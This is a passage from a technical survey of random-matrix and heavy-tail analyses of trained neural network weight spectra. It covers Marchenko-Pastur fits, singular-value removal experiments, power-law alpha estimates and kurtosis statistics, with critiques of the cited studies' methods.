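Thamm and colleagues ran these tests on image classifiers. They trained fully connected networks and a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and downloaded larger networks (AlexNet, VGG16 and VGG19) already trained on the ImageNet photographs. They compared the gaps between unfolded singular values with the Wigner surmise using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest distance between two cumulative distributions. The test didn't reject the surmise at the 5% level for any of the 22 weight matrices, and the lowest p-value was 0.16.

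That match is slightly too good. If the surmise held exactly and the p-values were accurate, 22 independent tests would produce at least one value below 0.16 about 98% of the time. A likely reason is that unfolding uses the same singular values to set the average gap to 1, which pulls the observed gaps towards the prediction, and the standard p-value doesn't account for this. Thamm and colleagues also fitted the Brody family of gap distributions, whose parameter is 1 for the surmise and 0 for independent points, and got values from 0.79 to 1.04. The number variance gave the same result, growing logarithmically after training much as it does for random initial weights.

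The singular vectors did depart from the random-matrix prediction. In the 512-by-512 layer, most of them had entries that looked Gaussian, but the p-values fell towards the largest singular values. The 1,024-unit network, AlexNet and VGG19 showed the same trend, and the inverse participation ratios also rose towards the largest singular values. Thamm and colleagues concluded that image classifiers store what they learn in a few large singular values and their vectors.

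The exception was one layer in the small convolutional network, where the vectors at *both* ends of the spectrum departed from randomness. That layer's matrix had a rank of only 300, so the paper treats the result as less reliable.

### Fitting the edge to a trained matrix

An untrained matrix needs no fitting because its noise standard deviation, $\sigma$, is chosen at initialisation. After training, the remaining noise may have a different standard deviation, which researchers have to estimate from the same spectrum they want to test. Thamm and colleagues set the lower edge to the smallest observed singular value, then fitted the upper edge and the variance separately. Their curve therefore has one more free parameter than the strict Marchenko-Pastur law, and they interpret this parameter as an estimate of how much of the spectrum is still random.

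Fitting the null reduces the test's power, since the test can't detect any change that the fitted curve can reproduce. If training increased every singular value by a fifth, the fitted curve would stretch too and match just as well. Changes to the bulk do occur in practice. *Single-Head Attention in High Dimensions* (Boncoraglio, Erba and colleagues, 2025) lists a deformed bulk and isolated outliers among the reproducible features of trained attention layers.

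In the 4,096-by-1,024 example, the noise has a squared norm of about 1,678 and an upper edge at 1.92. Suppose training adds twenty patterns of strength 5, which together add 500 to the squared norm. Estimating $\sigma$ from the variance of all the entries then puts the upper edge too high, at 2.19. The twenty strong patterns still stand out, but weaker ones can be missed, because a pattern now needs a strength of 1.57 to cross the edge, compared with 0.91 for the correct edge. The lower edge also rises, from 0.64 to 0.73, and about 40 of the noise singular values fall below it, where they look like signals.

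Estimating the variance from the middle of the spectrum avoids most of this, because strong signals have little influence there. An accurate p-value also requires refitting the null to every simulated copy. Thamm and colleagues instead subtracted the initial weights from the trained ones and found a low-rank part plus another random-looking bulk, so even the change made by training was partly noise.

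The choice of estimate can change how many singular values lie above the threshold. *Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices* (Nishikawa, Shimizu and Hashiguchi, 2025) compares two methods on small image classifiers. The first, bulk eigenvalue matching analysis, fits the law to the middle of the spectrum, while the second smooths the spectrum into a curve and fits the law to that. In the first layer of a fully connected network trained on CIFAR-10, the first method left 226 of 1,024 singular values above the threshold and the second left 260. For the same kind of network trained on handwritten digits, an easier task, the counts were 51 and 47.

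To judge the thresholds, Nishikawa and colleagues estimated how closely each retained singular vector matches the learned direction behind it. They used the squared-cosine formula of Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi and gave more weight to singular values far above the threshold. The weighted averages were between 0.84 and 0.98 and rarely differed much between the two thresholding methods. The singular values that only one method retained were close to the edge and made little difference to performance. When they removed all singular values below the threshold from every layer of one convolutional network, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 76.3% with either method.

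These scores can't show whether the threshold separates learning from noise, because the formula assumes the matrix is a low-rank signal plus independent noise. On artificial matrices with two planted signals, the formula was accurate to about 0.001. Nobody knows the true directions in a trained network, so the assumption must hold for a high score to mean that the retained vectors are close to them.

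A poor estimate of the noise can cause much larger errors. *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* estimates the noise variance in 11 pretrained transformers by dividing the median squared singular value by $1+\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the ratio of the matrix's longer side to its shorter one. For a square matrix, this gives about a third of the true noise variance, although the paper describes the difference from the exact value as slight. If this estimate is used in the standard formula for the edge, about 31% of the singular values of a purely random square matrix would count as outliers, and they would account for about 72% of its squared norm.

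The table compares some of the paper's counts, averaged over layers, with the number that pure noise of the same shape would give.

| Matrices | Shape | Reported outliers | Expected from pure noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B, query | 4,096 × 4,096 | 1,519 | 1,290 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, value | 4,096 × 4,096 | 1,392 | 1,290 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, key | 1,024 × 4,096 | 341 | 140 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, value | 1,024 × 4,096 | 219 | 140 |
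| Qwen2.5-0.5B, value | 128 × 896 | 13 | 11 |

The trained matrices have more outliers than the noise figure in every row, but noise alone would produce most of the outliers reported for the square ones. The paper also reports that value matrices, which extract the information a head passes on, have far fewer outliers in models where several query heads share one value head, and suggests that learned structure in these matrices is more spread out. But sharing heads also makes the value matrix smaller and less square, and the change in shape alone would cut the outlier count from about 1,290 to about 140. Running the same code on one random matrix of each shape would have revealed the problem.

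### Departures at the small end

Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, applied the comparison to the pretrained language models BERT, Pythia-410M and Llama-3.1-8B. Each transformer block contains query, key and value matrices, an attention-output matrix that writes the heads' results back to the residual stream, and a feed-forward part, where an up-projection expands the vector into a wider layer and a down-projection shrinks it back. Llama also has a gate-projection alongside the up-projection.

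In all three models, the query matrices had larger outliers than the attention-output matrices, which stayed close to the random prediction. The spectra also varied with depth. In Pythia, block 20 had many more large singular values than block 2.

More surprisingly, several matrices had singular values below the lower edge, including the up- and down-projections in Pythia and the up- and gate-projections in Llama. These matrices aren't square, so their lower edge lies above zero. In the 4,096-by-1,024 example, a singular value of 0.3 would fall outside the range predicted for noise, as would one of 3. A square matrix has a lower edge of zero, so it can't have singular values below it.

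Staats and colleagues set the noise level from the variance of each whole matrix, partly because strong regularization had shrunk some of Llama's weights. As the worked example showed, ordinary noise can then fall below the predicted lower edge. Their case for learned structure below that edge therefore depends on a second measurement, which involves the data.

They ran text through each model, computed the covariance matrix of the activations entering a layer, and took its eigenvectors $f_j$, the directions along which the inputs vary independently. For each input singular vector $v_k$ of the weight matrix they recorded the best match,

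$$O_k = \max_j\,(v_k \cdot f_j).$$

For random vectors, the largest overlap over hundreds of directions would be around 0.12 in 768 dimensions and 0.06 in 4,096. In the up-projection of BERT's block 10, the overlap exceeded 0.5 at both ends of the spectrum and was considerably lower in between. Pythia's attention-output matrix had no singular values outside the random range and no notable overlap anywhere. If BERT's low-end departures were noise that fell below a misplaced edge, they would not be expected to align with the data, so they are very unlikely to be an artefact of the fit.

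Pythia's developers published checkpoints from throughout its training, so Staats and colleagues could also test whether training produced the overlap. They found none at initialisation. After 1,000 updates, the largest singular directions had begun to align with the data in every type of matrix, though the attention-output matrix later lost much of this alignment. The overlap for the smallest singular values appeared only in the later stages of training.

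These results show that the common habit of treating only large outliers as signal would mean missing a set of directions in a transformer, below the upper edge, that training has clearly shaped. The habit worked well enough for image classifiers. In one small classifier that Staats and colleagues trained, removing the smallest 20% of singular values made almost no difference to accuracy.

### What happens when singular values are removed

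To test whether the network also uses the directions that depart from the random-matrix prediction, researchers usually set some singular values to zero, rebuild the matrix and measure how much worse the model performs.

Staats and colleagues sorted each matrix's singular values by size into ten equal groups. They then zeroed one group at a time in all of Pythia's matrices of a given type and measured perplexity, the exponential of the average prediction error, which rises as a model gets worse. Removing the largest tenth raised perplexity greatly for every matrix type. In the query, key and value matrices, the increase shrank steadily as the removed values got smaller. But in the up- and down-projections, removing the smallest tenth raised perplexity more than removing groups from the middle, even though the middle values are larger. The NeurIPS 2025 version of *Small Singular Values Matter*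 reports that removing the singular values outside the random range raises perplexity far more than removing those inside it.

A short calculation shows how a smaller singular value can matter more. Zeroing $\nu_k$ changes the layer's output for an input $x$ by a vector of length $\nu_k\,|v_k\cdot x|$, so the average squared change is

$$\nu_k^2 \; \mathbb{E}\left[(v_k \cdot x)^2\right].$$

The second factor measures how strongly the inputs use the direction $v_k$. A singular value of 0.3 contributes 9 when this factor is 100, more than the roughly 1.6 contributed by a singular value of 1.28 when the factor is 1. The overlap with the activation covariance suggests that some of the smallest singular values belong to heavily used directions. Ranking by singular value alone would put those directions last.

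Researchers had disagreed about whether small singular values matter in transformers, and some had found that removing them improved performance. Staats and colleagues removed the smallest tenth of these values from BERT either before or after fine-tuning it on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. Accuracy stayed within the spread of five random seeds when they removed the values before fine-tuning, but fell sharply when they removed them afterward. According to the NeurIPS version of the paper, the smallest tenth is in some cases the third most influential part of the spectrum after fine-tuning.

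The researchers infer that small singular values become important mainly through fine-tuning. The experiment supports this only in part, because a model fine-tuned after the removal can repair the damage. Removing the smallest tenth may have been harmless because those values held nothing useful, or because the model relearned elsewhere what they held. Pythia's perplexity also rose when the researchers removed its smallest singular values, even though it had not been fine-tuned on a task.

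#### Damage from changed scale

Removing the outliers from an attention matrix can shrink the matrix's outputs enough to make the model fail, regardless of what information the outliers carried. *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* zeroed all 112,458 singular values it classed as outliers in Mistral-7B's attention matrices, about a third of the total. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 0.627 to 0.269, close to the 0.25 expected from guessing. Scores on two common-sense tests also fell to near chance.

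These outliers held 87.5% of the squared norm in the query matrices and 74.7% in the key matrices. For inputs spread evenly over all directions, removing them would shrink the query vectors to about 35% of their length and the key vectors to about 50%. The attention scores would then be roughly a fifth of their usual size, and each head would spread its attention much more evenly. Removing the outliers could therefore ruin a model even if the information were stored elsewhere.

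For comparison, the paper zeroed the same number of randomly chosen bulk singular values, but in LLaMA-2-7B rather than Mistral. MMLU accuracy fell from 0.458 to 0.329. This control matches the number of singular values removed but not their share of the squared norm. In LLaMA-2's query matrices, removing the outliers would take away about 88% of the squared norm, while removing the bulk values took away about 7%. A fairer control would remove the same squared norm, or rescale the remaining matrix to its original norm.

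The bulk results are more informative because even such a small cut did noticeable harm. In LLaMA-3-8B, zeroing 7,013 bulk singular values in the value matrices alone lowered MMLU accuracy from 0.660 to 0.254. The paper used only one random subset for each such test and recommends averaging over several. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that everything below the edge is noise, and the paper says that the bulk contains learned structure.

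#### Redundancy and retraining

Removal can also make an important part look useless. If two heads carry the same information, deleting either one changes little, so testing them one at a time makes both look unimportant. Removing the same tenth from every matrix of a type reduces this risk, but matrices of another type can still hold a copy of the information and compensate for the loss.

Pruning studies, which try to make networks smaller, add a complication because they usually retrain the network after each cut. In *Pruning Deep Neural Networks via the Marchenko-Pastur Distribution*, Berlyand, Bourdais and colleagues (2026) pruned ViT-B/16, a transformer that classifies ImageNet photographs, and fine-tuned it for one epoch per round. Its accuracy before pruning was 85.11%.

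| Method | 10% of weights removed | 30% | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the smallest weights | 85.16 | 84.46 | 81.67 | 67.44 |
| Cut below the Marchenko-Pastur edge | 85.14 | 84.55 | 82.57 | 71.53 |
| Cut too much, then restore useful weights | 84.98 | 84.55 | 83.27 | 77.94 |

At 70%, using the edge to choose what to remove retains about four points more accuracy than ranking weights by size. The third method does even better. It uses the random-matrix fit only to decide how much to prune in each layer, then puts back the weights that help most. Berlyand and colleagues call cutting exactly at the edge too coarse and say that not every direction below it is noise.

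They also found that a single network can contain matrices that fit the law very well and others that fit it badly. In one projection matrix of ViT-B/16, 99.73% of the spectrum belonged to the bulk and the fit was nearly perfect. In another, only 73% did, and the error was much larger. A pruning rule that treats every layer alike will therefore cut too much from some layers and too little from others. But none of the three methods assigns pruning budgets to layers at random, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the spectral fit and how much from the restoration step.

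### Random weights that the network depends on

A large drop in accuracy after removal shows that the network relies on the removed part, but not that training shaped it. Staats and colleagues demonstrate this with two small image classifiers. They trained one normally, and it reached 53.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10. In the other, they froze the first two layers at their random initial values and trained only the rest, and it reached 46%. They then zeroed singular values in the first two layers of both networks until the sum of the singular values had fallen by 80%. The normal network still scored 50%, while the one with frozen layers fell to random guessing.

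Removing parts of the frozen layers did far more damage than in the normal network, even though the frozen layers contained no learned structure. The later layers had adapted during training to the random layers' output, and the details they needed from it were easy to destroy. In the normal network, training had made the early layers more robust to the loss. The drop in accuracy alone would therefore wrongly suggest that the frozen layers had more learned structure.

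The signs of trained weights may be a much larger example of useful randomness. In *Sign Lock-In*, Sakai and Ichikawa (2026) replaced every weight in three pretrained models, including the language model TinyLlama, with +1 or −1 according to its sign. They sampled square blocks from the resulting matrices and compared the blocks' singular values with those of matrices filled by fair coin flips. The two distributions were close in every layer. The signs were also hard to compress, needing nearly one bit per weight, while the weights' magnitudes were much easier to compress.

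The comparison shows that most of the sign spectrum looks like noise, but it could miss a few learned patterns. It used the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, which hardly responds to outliers. Ten outliers among 1,000 singular values would move it by only about 0.01. Sakai and Ichikawa traced the noise to initialisation. They trained a transformer from scratch and counted how many weights had changed sign. The share generally stayed well below the 50% expected if training had scrambled the signs, so most weights still had their random initial sign.

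Their explanation is that a weight taking small steps can change sign only by passing close to zero, and few weights do so more than once. If $h$ is the probability that a weight ever enters a narrow band around zero, and $g$ is an upper limit on the probability that it returns after moving well away, then for steps of bounded size

$$P(\text{at least } k \text{ sign changes}) \le h\,g^{\,k-1}.$$

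In models ranging from about 30 million to over 10 billion weights, the fitted values of both $h$ and $g$ fell as the models grew.

Training therefore adjusts the sizes of the weights around a mostly fixed random pattern of signs. If we kept the trained sizes but redrew the signs at random, the new matrix would pass the same spectral test. But it would, on average, be uncorrelated with the original, and later layers would receive inputs they were never trained to use.

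## Power-law fits to the spectrum

In many large networks there is no clear gap between the bulk of the spectrum and the outliers. The eigenvalues (the squared singular values) thin out gradually over a long range. On a plot with logarithmic axes, their density often falls along something close to a straight line, which suggests a power law:

$$p(\lambda) \propto \lambda^{-\alpha}, \qquad \lambda_{\min} < \lambda < \lambda_{\max}.$$

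The exponent $\alpha$ is the steepness of that line, so a smaller $\alpha$ means a heavier tail. With $\alpha = 2$, the density at 10 is a hundredth of the density at 1, and with $\alpha = 4$ it is a ten-thousandth.

### Heavy-tailed self-regularisation

Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney built a theory of training around this tail in *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*. They treat a trained weight matrix as noise plus a strongly correlated part, and describe the phases its spectrum passes through as the correlated part grows. At first the Marchenko-Pastur law fits the whole spectrum. Then a few eigenvalues move past the upper edge and become distinct spikes. Later the edge gives way to a tail, and in the final, heavy-tailed phase no reasonable Marchenko-Pastur fit exists. A sixth phase, rank collapse, is a failure of training. Small and older networks tend to stop at the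 phase with spikes, while large modern ones reach the heavy-tailed phase.

The best argument for the theory is that, as Hodgkinson and colleagues stress, the eigenvalues of trained matrices are heavy-tailed but the individual entries are not. A handful of huge weights therefore can't explain the tail, which must come from how the weights are arranged. Martin and Mahoney propose that the weights absorb correlations from the data at many scales during training, and that $\alpha$ measures how far this has gone. If so, networks with lower $\alpha$ should perform better on new data. Anyone with the weights can compute $\alpha$, even without the training data.

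In early work, Martin and Mahoney's group scored each layer by $\hat\alpha = \alpha \log \lambda_{\max}$, which combines the shape of the tail with the size of the largest eigenvalue. They then averaged the scores over layers. Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026) recomputed these scores for the original image classifiers in *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*. The rank correlation with test accuracy was −1.00 among the ResNets, −1.00 among the DenseNets and −0.98 among the VGG networks.

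Martin and Hinrichs (2025), in *SETOL*, try to derive these measures from statistical mechanics. Their "semi-empirical" theory takes a layer's measured spectrum as input and returns an estimate of the layer's quality. In this theory, $\alpha = 2$ marks both ideal learning and the boundary beyond which the layer overfits. The theory also gives a second condition for ideal learning, based on one step of the renormalization group, a method from physics for simplifying systems with many interacting parts. Martin and Hinrichs report that the two measures agree well, both in a small three-layer network and in large pretrained ones. But both are functions of the same eigenvalues, so their agreement is only weak evidence that either measures quality. Martin also maintains WeightWatcher, the software built on heavy-tailed self-regularisation.

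### The alpha of pure noise

A common way to estimate $\alpha$ is the Hill estimator. It takes the $k$ largest of $n$ eigenvalues, sorted in ascending order, and averages their logarithmic distance from the next one down:

$$\hat\alpha_{\text{Hill}} = 1 + \frac{k}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} \ln\left(\lambda_{n-i+1}/\lambda_{n-k}\right)}.$$

The formula returns a number for any set of positive values, whether or not they follow a power law. Applied to the Marchenko-Pastur law, which has a sharp edge and no tail, it gives these values:

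| Shape of the random matrix | Top half of eigenvalues as the tail | Top tenth as the tail |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 × 4,096 | 2.1 | 6.5 |
| 4,096 × 1,024 | 3.5 | 10.6 |

A square matrix of pure noise can therefore give a fitted exponent of 2.1, almost the value that *SETOL* associates with ideal learning. The same noise gives 6.5 with a different cut-off. Martin and Mahoney choose the cut-off that gives the best fit, which avoids an arbitrary $k$ but means that the fits for two layers may cover quite different parts of their spectra.

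The effect of shape is just as much of a problem, because layers within one network have different shapes. In *Eigenspectrum Analysis of Neural Networks without Aspect Ratio Bias*, Hu, Goel and colleagues (2025) measured $\alpha$ in ResNet-34 and VGG-19 before any training. Some layers still had a much higher $\alpha$ than others, and the final layer's $\alpha$ rose with the network's width. In trained networks, too, the 512-by-100 final layer of a classifier with 100 classes looks badly trained by this measure. Noise of that shape would have an $\alpha$ of about 3.8 if the tail were taken to be the top half of the spectrum.

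That layer also has only 100 eigenvalues. For $k$ independent points, the standard error of the estimate is about $(\alpha - 1)/\sqrt{k}$, which is 0.28 for 50 tail points and a true exponent of 3. A difference of 0.5 between the estimates for two such layers could easily be due to chance.

Hu and colleagues correct for shape by using a sliding window to cut each matrix into overlapping blocks with the same aspect ratio. For an ordinary linear layer, they pool the eigenvalues of all the blocks and fit a single $\alpha$ to the pool. On untrained networks, the corrected scores were nearly identical across layers and no longer depended on width. Square blocks gave the best results in their image-classification tests. The correction gives every layer the same baseline, but with square blocks and the top half of the eigenvalues as the tail, noise would still score about 2.1 rather than zero.

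They tested the correction by using $\alpha$ to decide how heavily to prune each layer of a language model. With 80% of the weights of LLaMA-7B removed by a standard method, perplexity fell from 96.0 with the uncorrected $\alpha$ to 79.4 with the corrected one. With 70% of LLaMA-13B removed by a cruder method, it fell from 2,029 to 414, which is still too high for the model to be useful. The gains also depend on window size. For LLaMA-7B, most settings with 500-by-500 windows gave about the same perplexity as the uncorrected $\alpha$. In image classifiers, where they used $\alpha$ to set each layer's learning rate, the correction raised accuracy by only 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points.

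### Testing for a power law

A straight line on logarithmic axes is weak evidence, because many curves look straight over a short range. A lognormal distribution, for example, has a local exponent of

$$1 + \frac{\ln\lambda - m}{s^2},$$

where $m$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of $\ln \lambda$. With $s = 3$, the exponent changes by only about 0.26 while $\lambda$ grows tenfold.

A Hill plot shows the local slope of the cumulative distribution at successive points in the tail. A true power law has a constant exponent, so its plot has a plateau. Thamm and colleagues drew such plots for their image classifiers, averaging over windows of 20 eigenvalues, and found no convincing plateau in most of them. One layer of VGG19 had a fairly flat region corresponding to $\alpha \approx 2$, but the exponent rose to about 3 among the very largest eigenvalues.

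They also used the goodness-of-fit test that Aaron Clauset, Cosma Shalizi and Mark Newman published in 2009, in which the power law itself is the null model. They chose the cut-off that gave the best fit, estimated $\alpha$ above it and measured the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance between the data and the fit. They then drew 2,500 synthetic data sets from the fitted power law and fitted each one afresh. The p-value is the share of synthetic sets that fit worse than the real data.

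A further test compares the power law with a truncated one, $\lambda^{-\alpha}e^{-b\lambda}$, which bends downward at large values. The truncated version has an extra parameter and includes the plain power law as the case $b = 0$, so it should always fit at least as well. A better fit is evidence for truncation only if the improvement is larger than chance would produce.

| Layer | Fitted $\alpha$ | p-value of power law | Power law rejected? |
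|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network, layer 2 | 2.51 | 0.002 | yes |
| Small AlexNet, convolutional layer 2 | 2.14 | 0.963 | no |
| AlexNet, dense layer 1 | 2.29 | 0.0004 | yes |
| AlexNet, dense layer 2 | 2.25 | 0.0004 | yes |
| AlexNet, dense layer 3 | 3.02 | 0.999 | no |
| VGG19, dense layer 1 | 2.27 | 0.001 | yes |
| VGG19, dense layer 2 | 2.19 | 0.0007 | yes |
| VGG19, dense layer 3 | 2.07 | 0.059 | yes, truncated version fits better |

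Thamm and colleagues rejected a power law in six of the eight layers. One of the two layers where they could not reject it, the last layer of AlexNet, is the one Martin and Mahoney used to illustrate the heavy-tailed phase. The fitted exponents do not distinguish these two layers from the rest. Six of the eight exponents lie between 2.0 and 2.3, and five of those six come from layers where the power law was rejected.

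The goodness-of-fit test is probably too lenient. Its synthetic data sets consist of independent points, while real eigenvalues repel each other and so stay closer to a smooth curve. This makes the fit look better than it should and may explain p-values as high as 0.999.

Defenders of $\alpha$ can accept most of this. Hodgkinson and colleagues say that lognormal and truncated power-law tails can be empirically indistinguishable from power laws, and that truncated fits can be more informative for weight matrices. Hu and colleagues call power-law estimation inherently difficult and prefer the Hill estimator because it works more reliably when they use it to tune training. On this view, $\alpha$ summarizes how slowly the tail falls off, and it is useful if it predicts something. Thamm and colleagues also accept $\alpha$ as "a heuristic tool", but deny that it is a genuine property of the tail.

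The defenders' own random-matrix model points the same way. In the high-temperature Marchenko-Pastur ensemble of Hodgkinson and colleagues, the density of a weight matrix's large eigenvalues behaves like

$$p(\lambda) \propto \lambda^{\frac{\kappa}{2\gamma}+\frac{\kappa}{2}-1}\,e^{-b\lambda},$$

where $\gamma$ is the ratio of the matrix's sides, $\kappa$ sets how strongly eigenvalues repel each other and $b$ sets the cut-off. Its local exponent is

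$$b\lambda + 1 - \frac{\kappa(1+\gamma)}{2\gamma},$$

which rises steadily with $\lambda$, so a Hill plot would have no plateau. The power-law factor on its own always falls more slowly than $1/\lambda$. If this model is right, a fitted $\alpha$ of 2 or 3 comes from the exponential factor and from where the fit starts. *From SGD to Spectra* (2025) derives a gamma-type density, which has the same combination of a power and an exponential, from the equations of the training process, although it describes the result as having power-law tails.

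### Does alpha rank models?

If $\alpha$ does not require an exact power law, the case for it depends on how accurate its predictions are. Wilson and colleagues, including Mahoney, ran the most recent test. They compared several measures on torchvision's pretrained image classifiers, using both the old weights from the original studies and the weights available in May 2026. The table gives each measure's rank correlation with test accuracy, which should be near −1 if the measure is lower for better models.

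| Models | $\alpha$ | $\hat\alpha$ | Largest eigenvalue alone | Free energy of last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old weights: ResNet, DenseNet, VGG | 0.54 | −0.87 | −0.89 | 0.48 |
| Current weights, no dropout | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.35 | −0.71 |
| Current weights, dropout before last layer | −0.08 | −0.45 | −0.66 | 0.00 |
| Vision transformers | 0.77 | 0.07 | −0.31 | 0.14 |

On the old weights, $\hat\alpha$ predicts well, but the largest eigenvalue predicts just as well without any fit to the tail. The exponent $\alpha$ alone predicts in the wrong direction. The success of $\hat\alpha$ therefore seems to come mostly or entirely from the scale of the weights, not the shape of the tail. On current weights trained without dropout (randomly switching units off during training), $\hat\alpha$ also predicts in the wrong direction. Wilson and colleagues suggest that the newer weights, which developers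 have tuned harder for accuracy, may be over-regularized.

The perfect correlations within families were fairly weak evidence. Torchvision has only four DenseNets and five standard ResNets, so a random ordering would match the accuracy ranking once in 24 tries for the DenseNets and once in 120 for the ResNets. Deeper networks in each family also tend to be more accurate, so any layer average that rises or falls with depth can produce a perfect ranking. Ranking by weight scale also doesn't work for language models. Wilson and colleagues cite earlier work in which the squared norm of the weights ranked them in the opposite order.

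The free energy in the last column is their proposed replacement. It comes from a Bayesian estimate of how well the network's features suit the task, and at its best setting it reduces to a constant plus

$$\frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{\text{arithmetic mean of the eigenvalues}}{\text{geometric mean of the eigenvalues}}.$$

This is lowest when all the eigenvalues are equal, so it favours *flatter* spectra in the last layer. Wilson and colleagues also find that, within the high-temperature family, once the overall scale is right, the free energy keeps falling as the spectrum approaches the Marchenko-Pastur law. Only the need to fit the training data stops the weights from getting there. This is hard to reconcile with the slogan that heavier tails are better.

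The evidence for the new measure, the free energy, is also weaker than its correlations suggest. The correlation is −0.66 across six Pythia language models and −0.77 across six Qwen3.5 models, and neither is significant at the 5% level. In image classifiers, the free energy tracked test error closely during training, but only after the researchers had set one of its parameters using the epoch with the lowest test error.

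### Heavy tails from the optimiser

Training can produce heavy tails even when the data contain none. Stochastic gradient descent updates the weights using small random batches of examples. Hodgkinson and Mahoney (2020), in *Multiplicative noise and heavy tails in stochastic optimization*, write the update for linear regression as

$$w_{t+1} = A_t w_t + B_t,$$

where both $A_t$ and $B_t$ depend on the batch. Because $A_t$ multiplies the current weights, a run of unlucky batches can make them grow exponentially for a while, even if they shrink on average.

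A one-weight example shows how this creates a power law. Suppose each step doubles the weight with probability 1/5 and halves it with probability 4/5, then adds a small random number. The weight usually shrinks, but long runs of doubling occasionally make it very large. The exponent $\mu$ of the resulting tail solves $\mathbb{E}[A^\mu] = 1$, which here means

$$\tfrac15\, 2^{\mu} + \tfrac45\, 2^{-\mu} = 1, \qquad \mu = 2.$$

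The chance that the weight exceeds $t$ falls off roughly like $1/t^2$, although every random number in the process is bounded. Hodgkinson and Mahoney prove that linear regression with a constant step size always ends in a heavy-tailed distribution if the inputs can take any value. The exponent depends on the step size, the batch size and the spread of the data.

This mechanism makes the *weights* heavy-tailed, which researchers do not see in trained networks. *The Heavy-Tail Phenomenon in SGD* (2020) treats Martin and Mahoney's heavy-tailed eigenvalues as a sign that the weights are heavy-tailed too, but the later measurements contradict that inference. Hodgkinson and colleagues conclude that the mechanism, as studied so far, mainly applies to chaotic training. Researchers do not yet know whether a similar process could make the spectrum heavy-tailed without doing the same to the individual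 weights.

Large learning rates are a better candidate for the cause of heavy tails. In *Crafting Heavy-Tails in Weight Matrix Spectrum without Gradient Noise*, Kothapalli, Pang and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer networks on the full data set at every step, which removes the randomness of batches. The weight spectra still became heavy-tailed when the learning rate was large enough. The published version, *From Spikes to Heavy Tails* (2025), links the learning rate to both the early spike and the later tail. In these networks, the spike comes from learning a feature of the task, and further large steps mix it into the bulk. The shape of the tail therefore depends on both what the network learned and the learning rate.

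It is unclear how general this is. *A Full Adam Theorem for Spectral Heavy-Tail Onset* (2026) proves when a heavy tail appears under Adam, a widely used optimiser, in one idealised Gaussian model. It explicitly does not claim that Adam must produce heavy tails in general.

Hodgkinson and colleagues' model combines three causes of the power law: correlations in the data, a lower effective temperature (less randomness) late in training, and constraints that the network's architecture places on the eigenvectors. They argue that the data can't be the only cause, because different architectures trained on the same data have different exponents. This means that a difference in $\alpha$ between two networks need not reflect a difference in what they learned.

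Wilson and colleagues randomly permuted the training labels of CIFAR-10, so that the images contained no information about their labels, and trained a ResNet18 until it had memorised the labels. The high-temperature family still fitted the third-layer weights very well. A network can therefore match the proposed signature of trained weights without having learned any rule that works on new images. The good fit doesn't prove that the spectrum has a heavy tail, since the family includes the Marchenko-Pastur law as a limit.

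### Reading a single layer

Even if average $\alpha$ ranked models perfectly, researchers could not infer from the ranking what a heavy tail in one layer means. The ranking could come from depth, scale or learning rate and still help someone choose between models. To support a claim about structure in one layer, researchers need at least to repeat the fit, with the same cut-off, on that layer at initialisation. To connect the tail to the task, they would also need a copy of the network trained with the same settings on permuted labels.

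Thamm and colleagues showed that the tail of the spectrum can be only loosely related to what a network has learned. They rescaled the output and the loss so that one network changed its weights a great deal, another a moderate amount and a third very little ("lazy" learning). The network that changed most had more large singular values than the moderate one but was less accurate, at 52.7% against 55.2%. The lazy network reached 50.4%, even though the spectrum of its second layer had barely moved from the Marchenko-Pastur law. Restoring that layer's initial weights reduced accuracy to 42.3%, so the layer had learned something useful without developing a tail.

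The best evidence that $\alpha$ is informative about individual layers comes from pruning. AlphaPruning, the method that Hu and colleagues improved, removes more weights from layers with lighter tails. When the Wanda method removed 70% of LLaMA-7B's weights, average accuracy on seven tasks was 36.5% with the same share removed from every layer, 43.7% with AlphaPruning and 44.3% with the correction for shape. Ordering layers by $\alpha$ helps here, but Hu and colleagues don't compare it with ordering them by depth or type. The gain could therefore come from identifying which kinds of layer tolerate pruning, regardless of their tails.

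## Kurtosis of weights and their projections

Unlike fitting a tail exponent, computing kurtosis doesn't require deciding where the tail begins. Researchers can compute it for a weight vector, a whole matrix or a list of token scores and compare the result with the Gaussian value of 3. But a kurtosis above 3 may just be sampling error, especially if it is the largest of thousands of values, and several kinds of pure noise have a kurtosis well above 3.

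### Sampling error

For a large sample of standard Gaussian values, the sample kurtosis differs from 3 by approximately the average of

$$x^4 - 6x^2 + 3$$

over the sample. The middle term appears because kurtosis divides by the squared variance, which partly cancels the effect of a sample that happens to be too spread out. This polynomial has mean 0 and variance 24, so the standard error of the kurtosis is

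$$\sqrt{24/n}.$$

For n independent Gaussian values, the standard error of the sample kurtosis is about √(24/n), which is 0.153 for a weight vector with 1,024 entries and 0.014 for 128,000 token scores, roughly the vocabulary size of Llama 3.1.

A researcher who ranks 10,000 neurons by kurtosis will look first at the largest value. If the neurons were all Gaussian vectors with 1,024 entries, a normal approximation would put that value near 3.58. The true value is closer to 3.8, because one extreme entry can raise kurtosis far more than anything can lower it. A neuron with a kurtosis of 3.6 is four standard errors above the Gaussian value, yet several in 10,000 would reach that value by chance. With 128,000 values per neuron, the distribution of kurtosis is nearly symmetric, and the largest of 10,000 would be about 3.05.

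These figures assume independent values, but token scores are not independent. Tokens such as "ride", "Ride" and "riding" have similar vectors, so a neuron that raises the score of one tends to raise them all. If the vocabulary consisted of groups of ten near-copies, 128,000 scores would carry as much information as 12,800 independent ones, and the standard error would be 0.043.

### Unequal scales

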